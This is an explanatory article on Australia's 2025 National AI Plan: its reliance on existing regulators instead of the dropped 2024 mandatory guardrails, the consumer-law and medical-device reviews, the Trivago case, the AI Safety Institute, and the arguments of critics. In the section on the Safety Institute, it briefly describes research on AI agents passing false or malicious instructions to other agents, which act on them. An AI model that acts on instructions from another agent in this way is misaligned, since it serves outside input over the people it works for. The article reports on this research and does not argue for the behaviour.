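# Australia's National AI Plan and its reliance on existing law

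## What the Plan says and what it replaced

The National AI Plan is the Australian federal government's policy document on artificial intelligence (AI). Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, released it on 2 December 2025. It covers investment, skills, public services and safety. On safety, the government decided to rely on existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, and the regulators that enforce them, rather than introduce a general AI statute. A new Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice.

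Fifteen months earlier, the same Labor government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. The Plan does not mention those guardrails or explain why the government set them aside. The government partly changed its approach in November 2026, when it announced a regulator for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### The law already in force

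Most of the laws the Plan relies on are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to conduct or harm regardless of the tool used. The ban on misleading customers, for instance, covers a false statement from a chatbot as well as one from a salesperson. According to the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (2025), Australian governments of every party have preferred such laws because they tend to promote useful innovation.

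Different regulators enforce federal law in different fields. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission handles competition and consumer protection, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) handles privacy. The eSafety Commissioner deals with illegal and harmful material online. In finance, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission regulates conduct, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Therapeutic Goods Administration covers medicines and medical devices, including software used for diagnosis or treatment.

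Each body can act only under its own statute, with its own powers and penalties. A lender that uses an AI model to refuse loans could answer to the securities regulator for its lending and to the OAIC for its handling of applicants' data, but the company that built the model may have no duty under either law to test it before it is used. Some regimes do apply before harm occurs, but they cover only particular products and services. Medical devices must meet safety rules before sale, and since March 2024 an enforceable code has required search engines to take steps to stop their AI features from returning child sexual abuse material.

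### The 2024 proposal

The guardrails grew out of a consultation that ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023. In January 2024, the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* promised a voluntary standard and an expert body to help develop mandatory rules. In September 2024, Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, released the voluntary standard and opened the mandatory proposal for public comment (Abbott, *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, 2024).

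In the proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), officials called the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. They gave several reasons. Many laws place duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service, and leave out the developers who build it. Legislators had drafted many of them on the assumption that a human being takes each decision. Regulators mostly step in after harm has occurred, and a person harmed by an opaque model may struggle to prove it. The department therefore wanted preventive duties. An organisation developing or deploying high-risk AI would have had to:

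1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles, staff training and a strategy for complying with the law;
2. run a risk management process that considers effects on people and communities as well as technical faults;
3. secure the system, check the quality of its data and disclose where the data came from;
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that qualified people can understand the system, oversee it and intervene;
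6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them or when they are dealing with AI, and make its best efforts to keep AI-generated content detectable;
7. give people a way to complain or to contest an outcome;
8. share information about data, models and risks with others in the supply chain;
9. keep technical records that outsiders can use to check compliance;
10. undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check against the other guardrails, before release and periodically after it.

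These duties would have added to existing law. The department stated that they would not exempt AI firms from any current obligation, and the OAIC's submission, *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, supported that arrangement. The question in 2024 was therefore whether existing law needed new rules to supplement it.

High-risk AI was to fall into two categories. One covered systems with known or foreseeable uses. Organisations would assess these against six principles. Five concerned types of risk: risks to a person's human rights; risks to physical or mental health and safety; adverse legal or similarly significant effects; risks to groups and the collective rights of cultural groups; and risks to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law. The sixth concerned how severe and extensive those harms might be. A service that scans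 CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not, nor would using face recognition to unlock one's own phone. The European Union and Canada had drawn up lists of high-risk uses. The department leaned towards principles because a list can include harmless uses, but it asked the public which approach to take.

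The other branch covered general-purpose models, which the department defined as models that can be used, or adapted for use, for a variety of purposes. Nobody can foresee everything such a model will do, so the department proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them. The definition is very broad and, on its face, covers a small, freely downloadable language model as well as the systems behind ChatGPT. The department seems to have recognised this problem, since it also asked whether a threshold of computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations, would better identify the dangerous models. Two of the proposed duties were aimed at the most advanced models. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to disclose the training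 run to the government.

There remained the matter of how to make any of this binding, for which the department set out three options.

| Option | How the guardrails become law | Who enforces them | Main weakness, in the department's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing laws | Agencies write them into each relevant statute | Existing regulators | Agencies adopt them unevenly; gaps between sectors persist |
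| A framework law | One statute defines high risk and the guardrails, which bind only once other laws refer to them | Existing regulators, with existing penalties | The reach of existing laws still limits it, so it may miss developers |
| A single AI Act | One statute imposes the duties directly | An independent AI regulator, new or adapted from an existing body | Duplication and complexity, unless Parliament drafts it well |

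The department chose none of the three, but its analysis favoured the last. It reasoned that only a single Act would reach developers throughout the economy and bring consistent enforcement. Where a sector's own law already met the standard, that law could take precedence. The department was much less favourable to the first option. It said that changing laws one at a time would probably make gaps and inconsistencies worse, could take longer, and would allow duties before release only where a statute already provided for them. Comments closed on 4 October 2024. In *Taking responsibility*, Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) count 275 submissions that the government had published by 17 October.

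### The voluntary documents

The first nine mandatory guardrails match, almost word for word, those in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which came out in the same month. The tenth mandatory guardrail called for a conformity assessment, while the tenth voluntary one asks organisations to engage with the people their systems affect. The standard is open to every organisation at every level of risk and carries no penalty. Its advice is mostly for deployers, who make up the bulk of Australian businesses using AI, and includes procurement guidance to help them pass requirements on to suppliers by contract. The department also meant the standard to prepare businesses for regulation, telling them that it set expectations for what future legislation might look like.

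That legislation was never enacted. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), published on 21 October 2025, condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The guidance is also voluntary and is meant for developers as well as deployers. It is the closest thing to the 2024 guardrails that the Plan kept.

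### The shift during 2025

No single announcement marks the end of the mandatory proposal. Husic, its sponsor, left cabinet first, and Ayres took over his portfolio after Labor's landslide in the May 2025 election. The podcast *PM lifts tech focus in new ministry* (Riley and Hendry, 2025) attributes Husic's exit to factional power plays within the party, so the reshuffle should not be read as a verdict on AI policy. However, it gave responsibility for the guardrails to a minister who had not launched them.

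The more important developments came in August, when the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended that ministers pause the guardrails and treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort (Allens, *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, 2025). At about the same time, Ayres told technology journalists that regulation had to be "careful" and "precise" (Watson, *Senator Tim Ayres promises 'resilience' as Australia shapes AI path*, 2025). On 21 August the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, closed the Economic Reform Roundtable, a three-day meeting on productivity. He promised to make AI "a national priority" and to oversee a gap analysis of existing laws, though some unions and academics wanted one overarching law instead (AAP, *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*). The department had published an account of the gaps a year earlier,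 so ordering another analysis put the burden of proof back on those who wanted new rules.

Chalmers also said that he and Ayres would speed up a national AI capability plan, according to Capital Brief's *Jim Chalmers lays out roundtable outcomes*. The government had promised the plan by the end of the year and, according to SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*, had described it in terms of investment, industry capability and skills. The National AI Plan appears to be the same project, renamed and with a chapter on safety added. The QLDR's *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan* (2025) reported that in October Charlton told a Brisbane audience to expect a national plan within months, and that the mandatory guardrails had yet to appear.

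### Three goals and nine actions

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) has three goals, with three actions under each. The economic material comes first and takes up more than half the document.

To capture the opportunities of AI, the government will build smart infrastructure, back Australian capability and attract investment. This part of the Plan is mostly about data centres. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than A$100 billion. The department lists three large announcements, by Firmus, Amazon and Microsoft, together worth up to about A$98 billion. A single Firmus project accounts for up to A$73.3 billion of that but has an initial investment of A$4.5 billion, so the total depends heavily on whether the project expands. The money is private; the government promised national principles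 for data centres, covering matters such as new renewable energy and efficient cooling, and said it would explore faster approvals for projects that meet them. Data centres drew about 2% of grid power in 2024, and the energy market operator expects their demand to triple by 2030.

Public money for AI comes to more than A$460 million, all of it "existing funding" that the government had already committed or made available. Over A$362 million is for research grants. The rest includes A$47 million for graduate scholarships, A$17 million for advice to small and medium-sized firms, and A$39.9 million for the wider AI sector, including the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt the technology.

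The second goal, spreading the benefits, covers business adoption of AI, support and training for workers, and better public services. The government was concerned about uneven take-up, as 40% of organisations in the cities were adopting AI, compared with 29% in the regions. It promised to consult unions on how workplaces introduce AI and to analyse whether workplace relations rules can deal with the risks. For public services, it pointed mainly to a separate plan of 12 November 2025, under which every agency will appoint a chief AI officer and every public servant will get training and secure access to generative AI tools.

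The Plan's third goal is to keep Australians safe by mitigating harms, promoting responsible practices and partnering on global norms. The government promotes responsible practices through voluntary guidance, including the six practices and advice on labelling AI-generated content. The action on global norms mostly lists declarations and partnerships that Australia had already joined. The government set out its reliance on existing law under the action on mitigating harms. Each agency and regulator remains responsible for AI in its own field and adjusts its rules "if necessary", while reviews of particular laws, such as those on privacy and health care, continue.

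This resembles the first of the department's 2024 options, under which agencies would have written the guardrails into their statutes. One large difference is that the Plan sets no common duties for agencies to add to their statutes, and leaves each agency to judge whether its own law needs to change.

The government made few new commitments with the Plan. In the media release *National AI Plan: Empowering all Australians*, Ayres and Charlton committed A$29.9 million to the AI Safety Institute, a sum that does not appear in the Plan. The institute itself had already been "recently announced". They also launched an "AI Accelerator" round of an existing grants programme that pairs companies with researchers, but gave no amount. The Plan also promised a strategy for international engagement on AI and an online platform to gather guidance for business in one place. Much of the rest collects programmes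 and reviews that were already under way.

The government set no numerical targets for investment, adoption or safety. It will monitor progress through official statistics, labour market reports and a tracker of business adoption. The Plan is separate from the arrangements for AI in defence, intelligence, national security and law enforcement agencies. The 2024 paper had also proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

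The Plan leaves open a return to regulation. Existing regulators are to report gaps in the law to the AI Safety Institute, and if "bad actors or broader harms" require more rules, the government "will not hesitate to intervene". The Plan does not specify how large a gap or what kind of harm would justify intervention.

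## The case for relying on existing law

Ministers present the Plan as a way to regulate AI through existing regulators. They argue that these bodies already have legal powers and know their industries, and can protect people sooner than a new regime could. In the July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton described the approach as "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". He expected governments to strengthen existing laws where necessary, with new powers and tougher enforcement.

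Charlton also argued that safety and economic growth conflict less than people assume. Public trust in AI is low, and people will not use systems they consider unsafe, so good protection should increase adoption. Supporters of a dedicated AI Act could accept all of that, but they disagree with him about which laws should provide the protection.

### Gaps first, new rules last

The Productivity Commission made the economic argument in *Harnessing data and digital technology*, its interim report of August 2025. It reasoned that many of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, are already unlawful, and that AI mostly makes them easier to commit or more common. It argued that regulators should first check whether current law covers a harm, and that the government should amend the law if it does not. The commission would accept AI-specific rules only where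 the government could not adapt the existing framework and a technology-neutral rule was not feasible. It therefore called for a pause on the guardrails until the checks were complete. In its final report, published in December 2025 after the Plan, the commission still treated AI-specific rules as a last resort.

For example, a bank can discriminate against loan applicants with a spreadsheet or a neural network, and the applicants suffer the same harm. A discrimination law covers both, while an AI law covers only the neural network and also imposes costs on banks that use one fairly.

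The commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It assumed that AI will raise multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at least 2.3% over ten years. Higher productivity encourages firms to invest, and the commission put the resulting rise in output per hour worked at about 4.3%. Australia's annual output is roughly A$2.7 trillion, and 4.3% of that is A$116 billion, so the figure appears to be how much larger yearly output would be at the end of the decade if people work the same hours.

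The commission acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the productivity gain. The estimate indicates what Australia could lose if regulation slowed adoption. It does not compare an economy with the guardrails to one without them, so it does not show whether the guardrails would have slowed adoption, or by how much.

Business groups had made similar arguments before the Plan came out. In November 2024 the Australian Finance Industry Association (AFIA) told Treasury that existing consumer law covered AI risks well enough and needed monitoring rather than AI-specific amendments, according to AFIA's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*. The Business Council of Australia had called for a national AI safety institute, as Information Age reported. The Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies, had stressed the benefits of adopting AI. In the Plan, the Department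 of Industry, Science and Resources used a Tech Council estimate that AI triage, combined with the national lung cancer screening programme, could raise the share of cancers found at stage 1 from 16% to 64%.

After the Plan's release, the law firm Mallesons told clients that they had "a green light to invest based on existing laws". Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* welcomed the lighter compliance burden and clearer policy. But the firm doubted that the Plan was the government's final position, and expected amendments to the laws on privacy, online safety, copyright, critical infrastructure and health care. Companies that build or use AI would then have to follow several changing statutes, so the Plan offers them limited certainty.

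### How the arrangement works

The government explained the mechanism in the Plan's chapter on safety, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. It has four steps:

1. Each regulator identifies AI harms in its own field and applies the law it already enforces.
2. The AI Safety Institute tests models, monitors harms and shares what it learns with regulators and ministers.
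3. Regulators report any gaps in the law to the institute.
4. The responsible minister and department decide whether to change the law.

The last step does not always require a new Act. Medical device law, for example, exempts some kinds of software through a legislative instrument, which a minister can amend. This is the best support for Charlton's claim about speed, since a general AI statute would have to pass Parliament before it protected anyone. But that speed depends on ministers choosing to act. The government set no deadline for acting on a reported gap and did not commit to publishing the reports.

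Much of the checking had begun before the Plan. The government listed these reviews and reforms:

| Area of law | Position when the Plan came out |
|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Treasury had finished its review; ministers would consult the states and territories on minor clarifications |
| Privacy | The attorney-general was working on a modernised Privacy Act |
| Online safety | Enforceable industry codes applied; the government was considering further limits on "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images, and reforms on algorithmic bias |
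| Copyright | The Attorney-General's Department was consulting on possible updates |
| Health care | The health department was reviewing how AI affects regulation of the sector |
| Medical devices | The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) had published its review |
| Work health and safety | Safe Work Australia had included AI in a wider review of the law |

Keeping existing law can be stricter on AI companies than changing it. In August, the Productivity Commission raised for discussion a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have made it easier for developers to train models on other people's work. The government later ruled out the exception.

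### What Treasury found in consumer law

The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) is the most detailed official test of the government's position. The Australian Consumer Law applies to almost every business, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) shares its enforcement with state and territory agencies. The review found that the law's protections were "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI products and that the ACCC did not need new powers specific to AI. It also judged Australian consumers to be about as well protected as those in the European Union and the United Kingdom, and better protected than those in Singapore.

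The law is strong largely because a business that misleads a customer breaks it even if the business acted honestly and reasonably. Some submissions raised concerns that this was harsh on firms whose chatbots "hallucinate", or make things up. Treasury saw no reason for an exception, because businesses must make sure that the technology they use is fit for purpose. A small firm that pays A$1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot is liable if the chatbot misleads its customers, but it can seek a remedy from the supplier if the fault made the chatbot unfit for purpose.

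The law also guarantees that goods will be of acceptable quality. Treasury gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that fails to turn and damages furniture. The owner has to show that the machine was not of acceptable quality, but does not have to find the fault in its software.

Treasury did find three problems. Different guarantees apply to goods and services, and it can be hard to tell whether an AI product is a good or a service. The definition of a manufacturer, as someone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods", does not fit software well. Manufacturers also have a defence if a safety defect did not exist when they supplied the product, which makes little sense for a smart fridge that they can later make unsafe through an update. Treasury suggested targeted amendments to address the first two problems and said the defence might need a technical amendment. The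 government described the possible amendments as "a handful of minor changes" in the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025).

The review is less reassuring about whether people can use their rights. A consumer who sues for damages must prove that the malfunction caused the loss, and the evidence may be inside a model that the company treats as a trade secret. The European Union had considered a rule that would presume the causal link in some cases. Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needed such a rule, and left detailed study of the burden of proof outside the review. It also cited a 2023 survey in which 31% of consumers who had acted on a recent problem with a purchase were still waiting for a resolution. That figure covers all kinds of products, so it points to a general weakness in enforcement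 that AI could make worse.

Psychological harm is another uncertain area. Submissions raised the risk of chatbots encouraging self-harm. Treasury thought the rules on defective goods might support a claim for psychological harm, but nobody had yet tested them in such a case, and no product had ever been recalled because of a risk of psychological injury.

Consumer law can also impose duties before sale. The minister may set mandatory safety standards for consumer goods, including rules on how manufacturers design and test them. One submission proposed using this power to make the Voluntary AI Safety Standard binding. Most of those consulted opposed AI standards for now, and Treasury found no evidence to justify them. The power does not extend to most services, so it would probably not cover many AI products supplied online.

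### A misleading algorithm in court

Treasury cited the ACCC's case against Trivago, a hotel comparison site, as an example of consumer law dealing with a misleading algorithm. Trivago, which is incorporated in the Netherlands, advertised in Australia that its site made it easy to find a hotel "for the best price". For each hotel, the site highlighted one offer in large green type. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee whenever a user clicked on one of their offers, and the algorithm that chose the highlighted offer gave great weight to the size of that fee.

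In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia held that Trivago had misled consumers about prices and about the nature of its service. He needed no special rule about algorithms, because the question was whether the website did what its advertising and layout led people to believe. Each side called computer scientists, who worked from the source code and other technical documents and agreed that in about 66% of listings the algorithm had highlighted a more expensive offer over a cheaper one.

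The case took three years and eight months to reach a penalty. The ACCC sued in August 2018 and won in January 2020, and Trivago lost an appeal that November. On 22 April 2022, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million and banned similar claims for five years. Trivago had argued for no more than A$15 million and the ACCC for at least A$90 million. The breaches ran from December 2016 to September 2019, continuing for about a year after the ACCC sued.

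Trivago admitted earning about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*. The ACCC put the amount consumers overpaid as a result at about A$38 million, while RNZ's *Australian court fines Trivago $45m for misleading customers on hotel pricing claims* (2022) gave the court's estimate as about A$30 million. The A$44.7 million penalty was therefore larger than either figure for consumers' losses but smaller than the fees. It went to the Commonwealth, and the orders included no refunds.

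Supporters of the Plan can fairly say that a law that doesn't mention AI was successfully enforced against Trivago, a foreign company with a complicated algorithm. But by then users had clicked about 57 million times on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest, and enforcement succeeded only because a well-resourced regulator pursued the case for years. Trivago's ranking system was also much easier to examine than a modern language model.

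### What the medical devices review found

Medical device law is a better answer to the complaint that existing law acts only after harm, because it applies before sale. A manufacturer that intends its software for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment must hold evidence that the product meets safety and performance requirements called the essential principles. Riskier devices get more scrutiny.

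In *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the TGA judged the medical device framework "largely appropriate" for AI. It advised against separate legal requirements for particular types of AI because their uses are virtually limitless. It also recommended leaving the essential principles unchanged for now and providing more guidance on how to apply them.

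The detailed findings are more worrying than that overall verdict. Many clinics use digital scribes, programs that summarise a consultation for the patient's record. Developers claim these are not medical devices, and no regulator had assessed them for safety or performance. Users told the TGA that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned. Scribes that do this appear to meet the legal definition of a medical device, and their suppliers may be breaking the law.

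The TGA found other weak points:

- An exemption for digital mental health tools was "no longer appropriate" and needed urgent review.
- Software that predicts the course of an illness counts as low risk and needs no independent assessment before sale, although clinicians increasingly use it to decide who gets treatment.
- The rules assume a product that stays the same after approval, and regulators have not yet tested them on AI that keeps changing.
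- Some developers were unwilling to accept responsibility. They expected health providers to check the software's output while limiting access to information about its training data.

The review can be read as an example of the Plan's approach, because a specialist regulator examined its own law and identified specific fixes. The TGA has since published guidance on when software counts as a device and made such software one of 12 compliance priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software*. But AI scribes had spread through clinics before anyone settled whether the law covered them. A new AI statute would not have solved that problem by itself, because a regulator would still have had to find the products and enforce the rules.

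### The AI Safety Institute

The reviews show why the arrangement needs a source of technical advice. A consumer or medicines regulator may know its industry well but be unable to test an advanced model. Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025, a week before the Plan. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres described its task as assessing the risks of AI "dynamically over time".

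The institute's remit covers upstream risks and downstream harms. Upstream risks arise from what a model can do and how its developer built and trained it. For example, a model might be able to help someone plan a cyberattack. Downstream harms affect people once a system is in use, such as when a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The institute studies upstream risks with technical and international partners. For downstream harms, it gathers and shares information so that the relevant regulator can act.

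Australia's AI Safety Institute has no enforcement powers. The ministers' announcement had promised a "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but in the Plan the government gave the institute the task of supporting regulators in that work. The job advertisement for its head, *General Manager AI Safety Institute*, describes it as neither a regulator nor a statutory body. According to its website, the institute is part of the industry department and works with AI developers under memorandums of understanding. Its access to their models therefore depends on their cooperation.

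Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, puts the institute's budget at A$29.4 million over four years (about A$7.4 million a year), slightly below the A$29.9 million that ministers announced. She compares this with about A$11 million a year for Singapore's institute, A$50 million over five years for Canada's, and around A$460 million allocated to Britain's in its 2025 spending review. Australia's budget is modest, not far below Canada's but much smaller than Britain's.

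Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, leads the institute. Charlton announced in July 2026 that Professor Paul Salmon would join that month to lead research on safety science, and that the team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. Agreements signed in May with the British and Canadian institutes give the Australians access to shared testing methods and expertise.

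By then the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners, in what Charlton called its first month of operations. He did not name the models or give results. Australia had taken part in international tests before the institute existed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a test that Australian researchers contributed to, which examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

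The institute also had two research projects. One, led by CSIRO, the national science agency, is on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. It looks at how humans can oversee and check very capable systems, and Charlton expected results later in 2026.

The other project, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined what happens when many AI agents deal with one another. One company's agent might pass on a false or malicious instruction that others act on, even though no single company has done anything wrong or can see the whole system. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a ministerial statement by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, lists this project as finished. Such failures are difficult for the Plan's approach to handle, because a regulator that supervises one industry may see only part of them. The institute can alert several regulators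 to the same risk, but each must still find a power in its own law to deal with it.

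## The case for binding AI rules

Critics of the Plan agreed that it left too much to old laws, but they wanted different remedies. Legal scholars mostly asked the government to finish its promised reforms and make existing rights easier to use. Unions and civil society groups wanted enforceable protections for workers and consumers. AI safety advocates wanted duties on the companies that build frontier models. These demands only partly overlap. For instance, a stronger Privacy Act would do little about a model that can help someone build a weapon.

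### Unfinished reforms and untested law

In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, published the day the Plan came out, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) argued that the government had a large backlog of law reform and no clear plan for completing it. They listed privacy, consumer protection, copyright, a digital duty of care for online services, and automated decisions by government. The last item dates from the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to raise welfare debts, many of them false.

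In the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney welcomed the idea of amending existing laws but saw "very little political appetite" for doing it. In 2024 Treasury had consulted on banning unfair trading practices and on competition rules that would bind powerful technology firms in advance. Neither proposal had become law, and Treasury had not published the submissions on competition. Nicholls asked ministers for a legislative timetable.

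In March 2026, the Australian Government (2026) responded to a parliamentary inquiry into workplace technology. It repeated its commitment to a digital duty of care and said it was still considering what privacy reforms were needed. This response is weak support for a policy that depends on keeping existing laws up to date.

Scholars also doubted that people could use the laws already in force. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) pointed out in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that responsibility for AI harms was still hard to establish, a problem the government had recognised years earlier. They found almost no test cases on AI in negligence, administrative, discrimination or consumer law. On privacy, Dana McKay of RMIT University told the Science Media Centre that a person may have a right to delete or correct their data, but a developer may be unable to remove it from a trained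 model.

An AI model's opacity does not defeat every legal claim. InnovationAus' *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* describes a lawsuit over human choices, such as a failure to warn users or negligent marketing, which a court can judge without examining the model's inner workings. The article concedes that individuals bear a "terrible cost" in such cases. Existing law may well cover many AI harms, but someone has to bring a costly lawsuit to find out.

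In December 2025 Jessica Russ-Smith, Immaculate Motsi-Omoijiade and Michelle Lazarus went further, calling in an article republished by Startup Daily for accountability that does not depend on individuals suing wealthy companies under outdated laws. They wanted Australia to align its rules with the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to risk and backs them with fines. They also wanted it to learn from New Zealand's Māori AI Governance Framework, which sets out principles for Indigenous control of data. Their warning that technology companies would treat Australia as a haven from stricter laws is less persuasive, because they named no company that had done so and the government had just refused developers a copyright exception. The government had also criminalised non-consensual deepfakes, although the article listed deepfakes among the gaps in the law.

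Other academics defended the Plan. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia told the Science Media Centre that a definition of AI precise enough for a court would probably also cover ordinary software. The 2024 proposal had the same problem with general-purpose models. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School preferred to analyse the gaps sector by sector because AI has many uses.

The critics had no finished foreign model to copy. Goldenfein and colleagues said Australia was out of step with the European Union, South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China, which all have rules on AI-specific risks. But Bello y Villarino and Fraser said that Europe was struggling to implement its rules for high-risk systems, and that Britain had no comprehensive AI law either. Their main complaint was that the Australian government's approach was unpredictable. Charlton had called regulatory certainty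 an important "insurance policy", yet the government had dropped one proposal and left several others half-finished.

### A rejected job applicant

Hiring shows how these problems combine. Discrimination law is well established and technology-neutral, so the government's reliance on existing law ought to be easy to defend here. AI is also common in hiring, with 62% of Australian organisations using it "moderately" or "extensively" in recruitment in 2024, according to an index cited in *How to protect jobseekers from AI-enabled discrimination* (Sheard, 2025).

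Suppose a 57-year-old woman records a video interview for an office job and is rejected the next morning. Software from an American supplier has scored every candidate, and the employer will meet only the top 20. She suspects the software marks down older people.

The Fair Work Act makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse to hire someone because of a protected attribute, including age. A person making a claim would have to show that they applied and that the employer turned them down, and allege that their age was a reason. The employer must then prove that age was not a reason. The Australian Government pointed to this rule in its March 2026 response, and added that employers cannot shift liability to an AI system. The rule is a good answer because it puts the burden of proof on the employer, which has better access to the evidence.

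The rule is hard to apply here because it concerns the employer's reasons. A manager could truthfully testify that he never considered her age and only followed the ranking. If the ranking favoured younger people, a court would have to decide whether age was still a reason for the refusal.

A rejected applicant could also claim indirect discrimination under the Age Discrimination Act. This covers a requirement that applies to everyone but disadvantages people of a certain age, unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. The claim does not require intent, so it suits a biased scoring tool better. But she must prove the disadvantage, and her own rejection is not enough. She needs the scores of older and younger candidates, which only the employer or the supplier has.

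A job applicant may not know that software scored her. The employer may know little more than that it did, since most of the tools in Natalie Sheard's research came "off the shelf", according to Information Age's *AI in hiring risks harm at unprecedented speed and scale*. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but the applicant would have to start legal action, and probably hire an expert, before she knew whether she had a case.

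One supplier, HireVue, drew 6% of its applicant data from Australia and New Zealand and nearly 80% from North America. That makes mistakes about Australian applicants more likely, though it does not show that the tool discriminated against any of them. Sheard's study of employers, *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, was qualitative, so it can show how discrimination might arise but not how often it does. In *Employment Discrimination by Algorithm* (2022), Sheard noted that the courts had given no guidance on these systems. Four years later, Bello y Villarino and Fraser still found almost no discrimination cases involving AI.

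The 2024 guardrails would have helped at several of these points, because they treated software that decides who is suitable for a job as high-risk. The employer would have had to tell her that AI informed the decision and give her a way to contest it. The supplier would have had to test the system and keep records. But the guardrails would not have changed the legal test for discrimination, and she might still have needed a regulator to examine the records for her.

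### Enforceable rights at work

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) supported the Plan. In *AI Plan welcomed by Australian Unions* (2025), ACTU assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell said the Plan had workers' rights "at its heart". But unions also wanted powers that the Plan did not give them. The ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* calls for employers to reach agreements with their workforce on job security, retraining, privacy and openness about the technology. A national AI Act and a new National AI Authority would back these agreements.

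The government offered consultation instead, which would still let an employer go ahead over its staff's objections. If an agreement were required, staff could hold out for better terms. The media union MEAA took a position similar to the ACTU's. It welcomed the Plan's commitment to monitor AI but wanted mandatory protections for workers and consumers, according to Drastic News' *AI ambitions must be tempered with mandatory protections for workers and consumers*.

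The unions' case is strongest on surveillance. Safety law requires employers to manage the psychological risks of intrusive monitoring, but the Fair Work Act generally leaves surveillance itself to the states and territories. The Australian Government cited three state and territory laws as examples, from Victoria (1999), New South Wales (2005) and the Australian Capital Territory (2011). A worker's protection therefore depends partly on where she works, and all three laws are older than the AI tools now in use. Angela Kintominas of the University of New South Wales wanted national rules that would let workers see, contest and delete the data employers hold about them.

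The government also cited two reviews beyond those of workplace and safety law listed in the Plan. One was of its gig-work legislation and the other was of the National Employment Standards, which set minimum conditions for employees. Macdonald, in *Government light touch regulation*, found no mention of AI in the terms of reference for either. The employment standards inquiry was to consider "the changing nature of work", which allows it to examine AI but does not guarantee that it will.

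Digital rights advocates wanted preventive law for everyone. In *Australia's National AI Plan*, Trovato quotes John Pane, chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, calling for European-style rules that apply before harm occurs. Trovato himself worried about enforcement because he expected the OAIC, the privacy regulator, to carry much of the burden without a matching increase in funding.

### What the polls can support

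Ministers and critics agree that public trust matters, and critics often cite polls to argue that the Plan will not earn it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a global survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that 77% of Australians agreed that AI regulation was necessary. Only 30% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate to make AI use safe.

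Those figures do not show that respondents wanted an AI Act. In the same survey, 80% expected oversight by the government and existing regulators, which is close to what the Plan sets out. And 90% were unaware of any Australian law or policy on AI, so few could judge whether the law was adequate.

Question wording also affects the results. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, surveyed 2,010 adults in January 2026. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports that the most popular choice was a balance between safety and innovation. When the pollsters removed that option, 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones. Only 9% had heard of the Plan or the AI Safety Institute. After reading a short description, most thought such measures could be effective.

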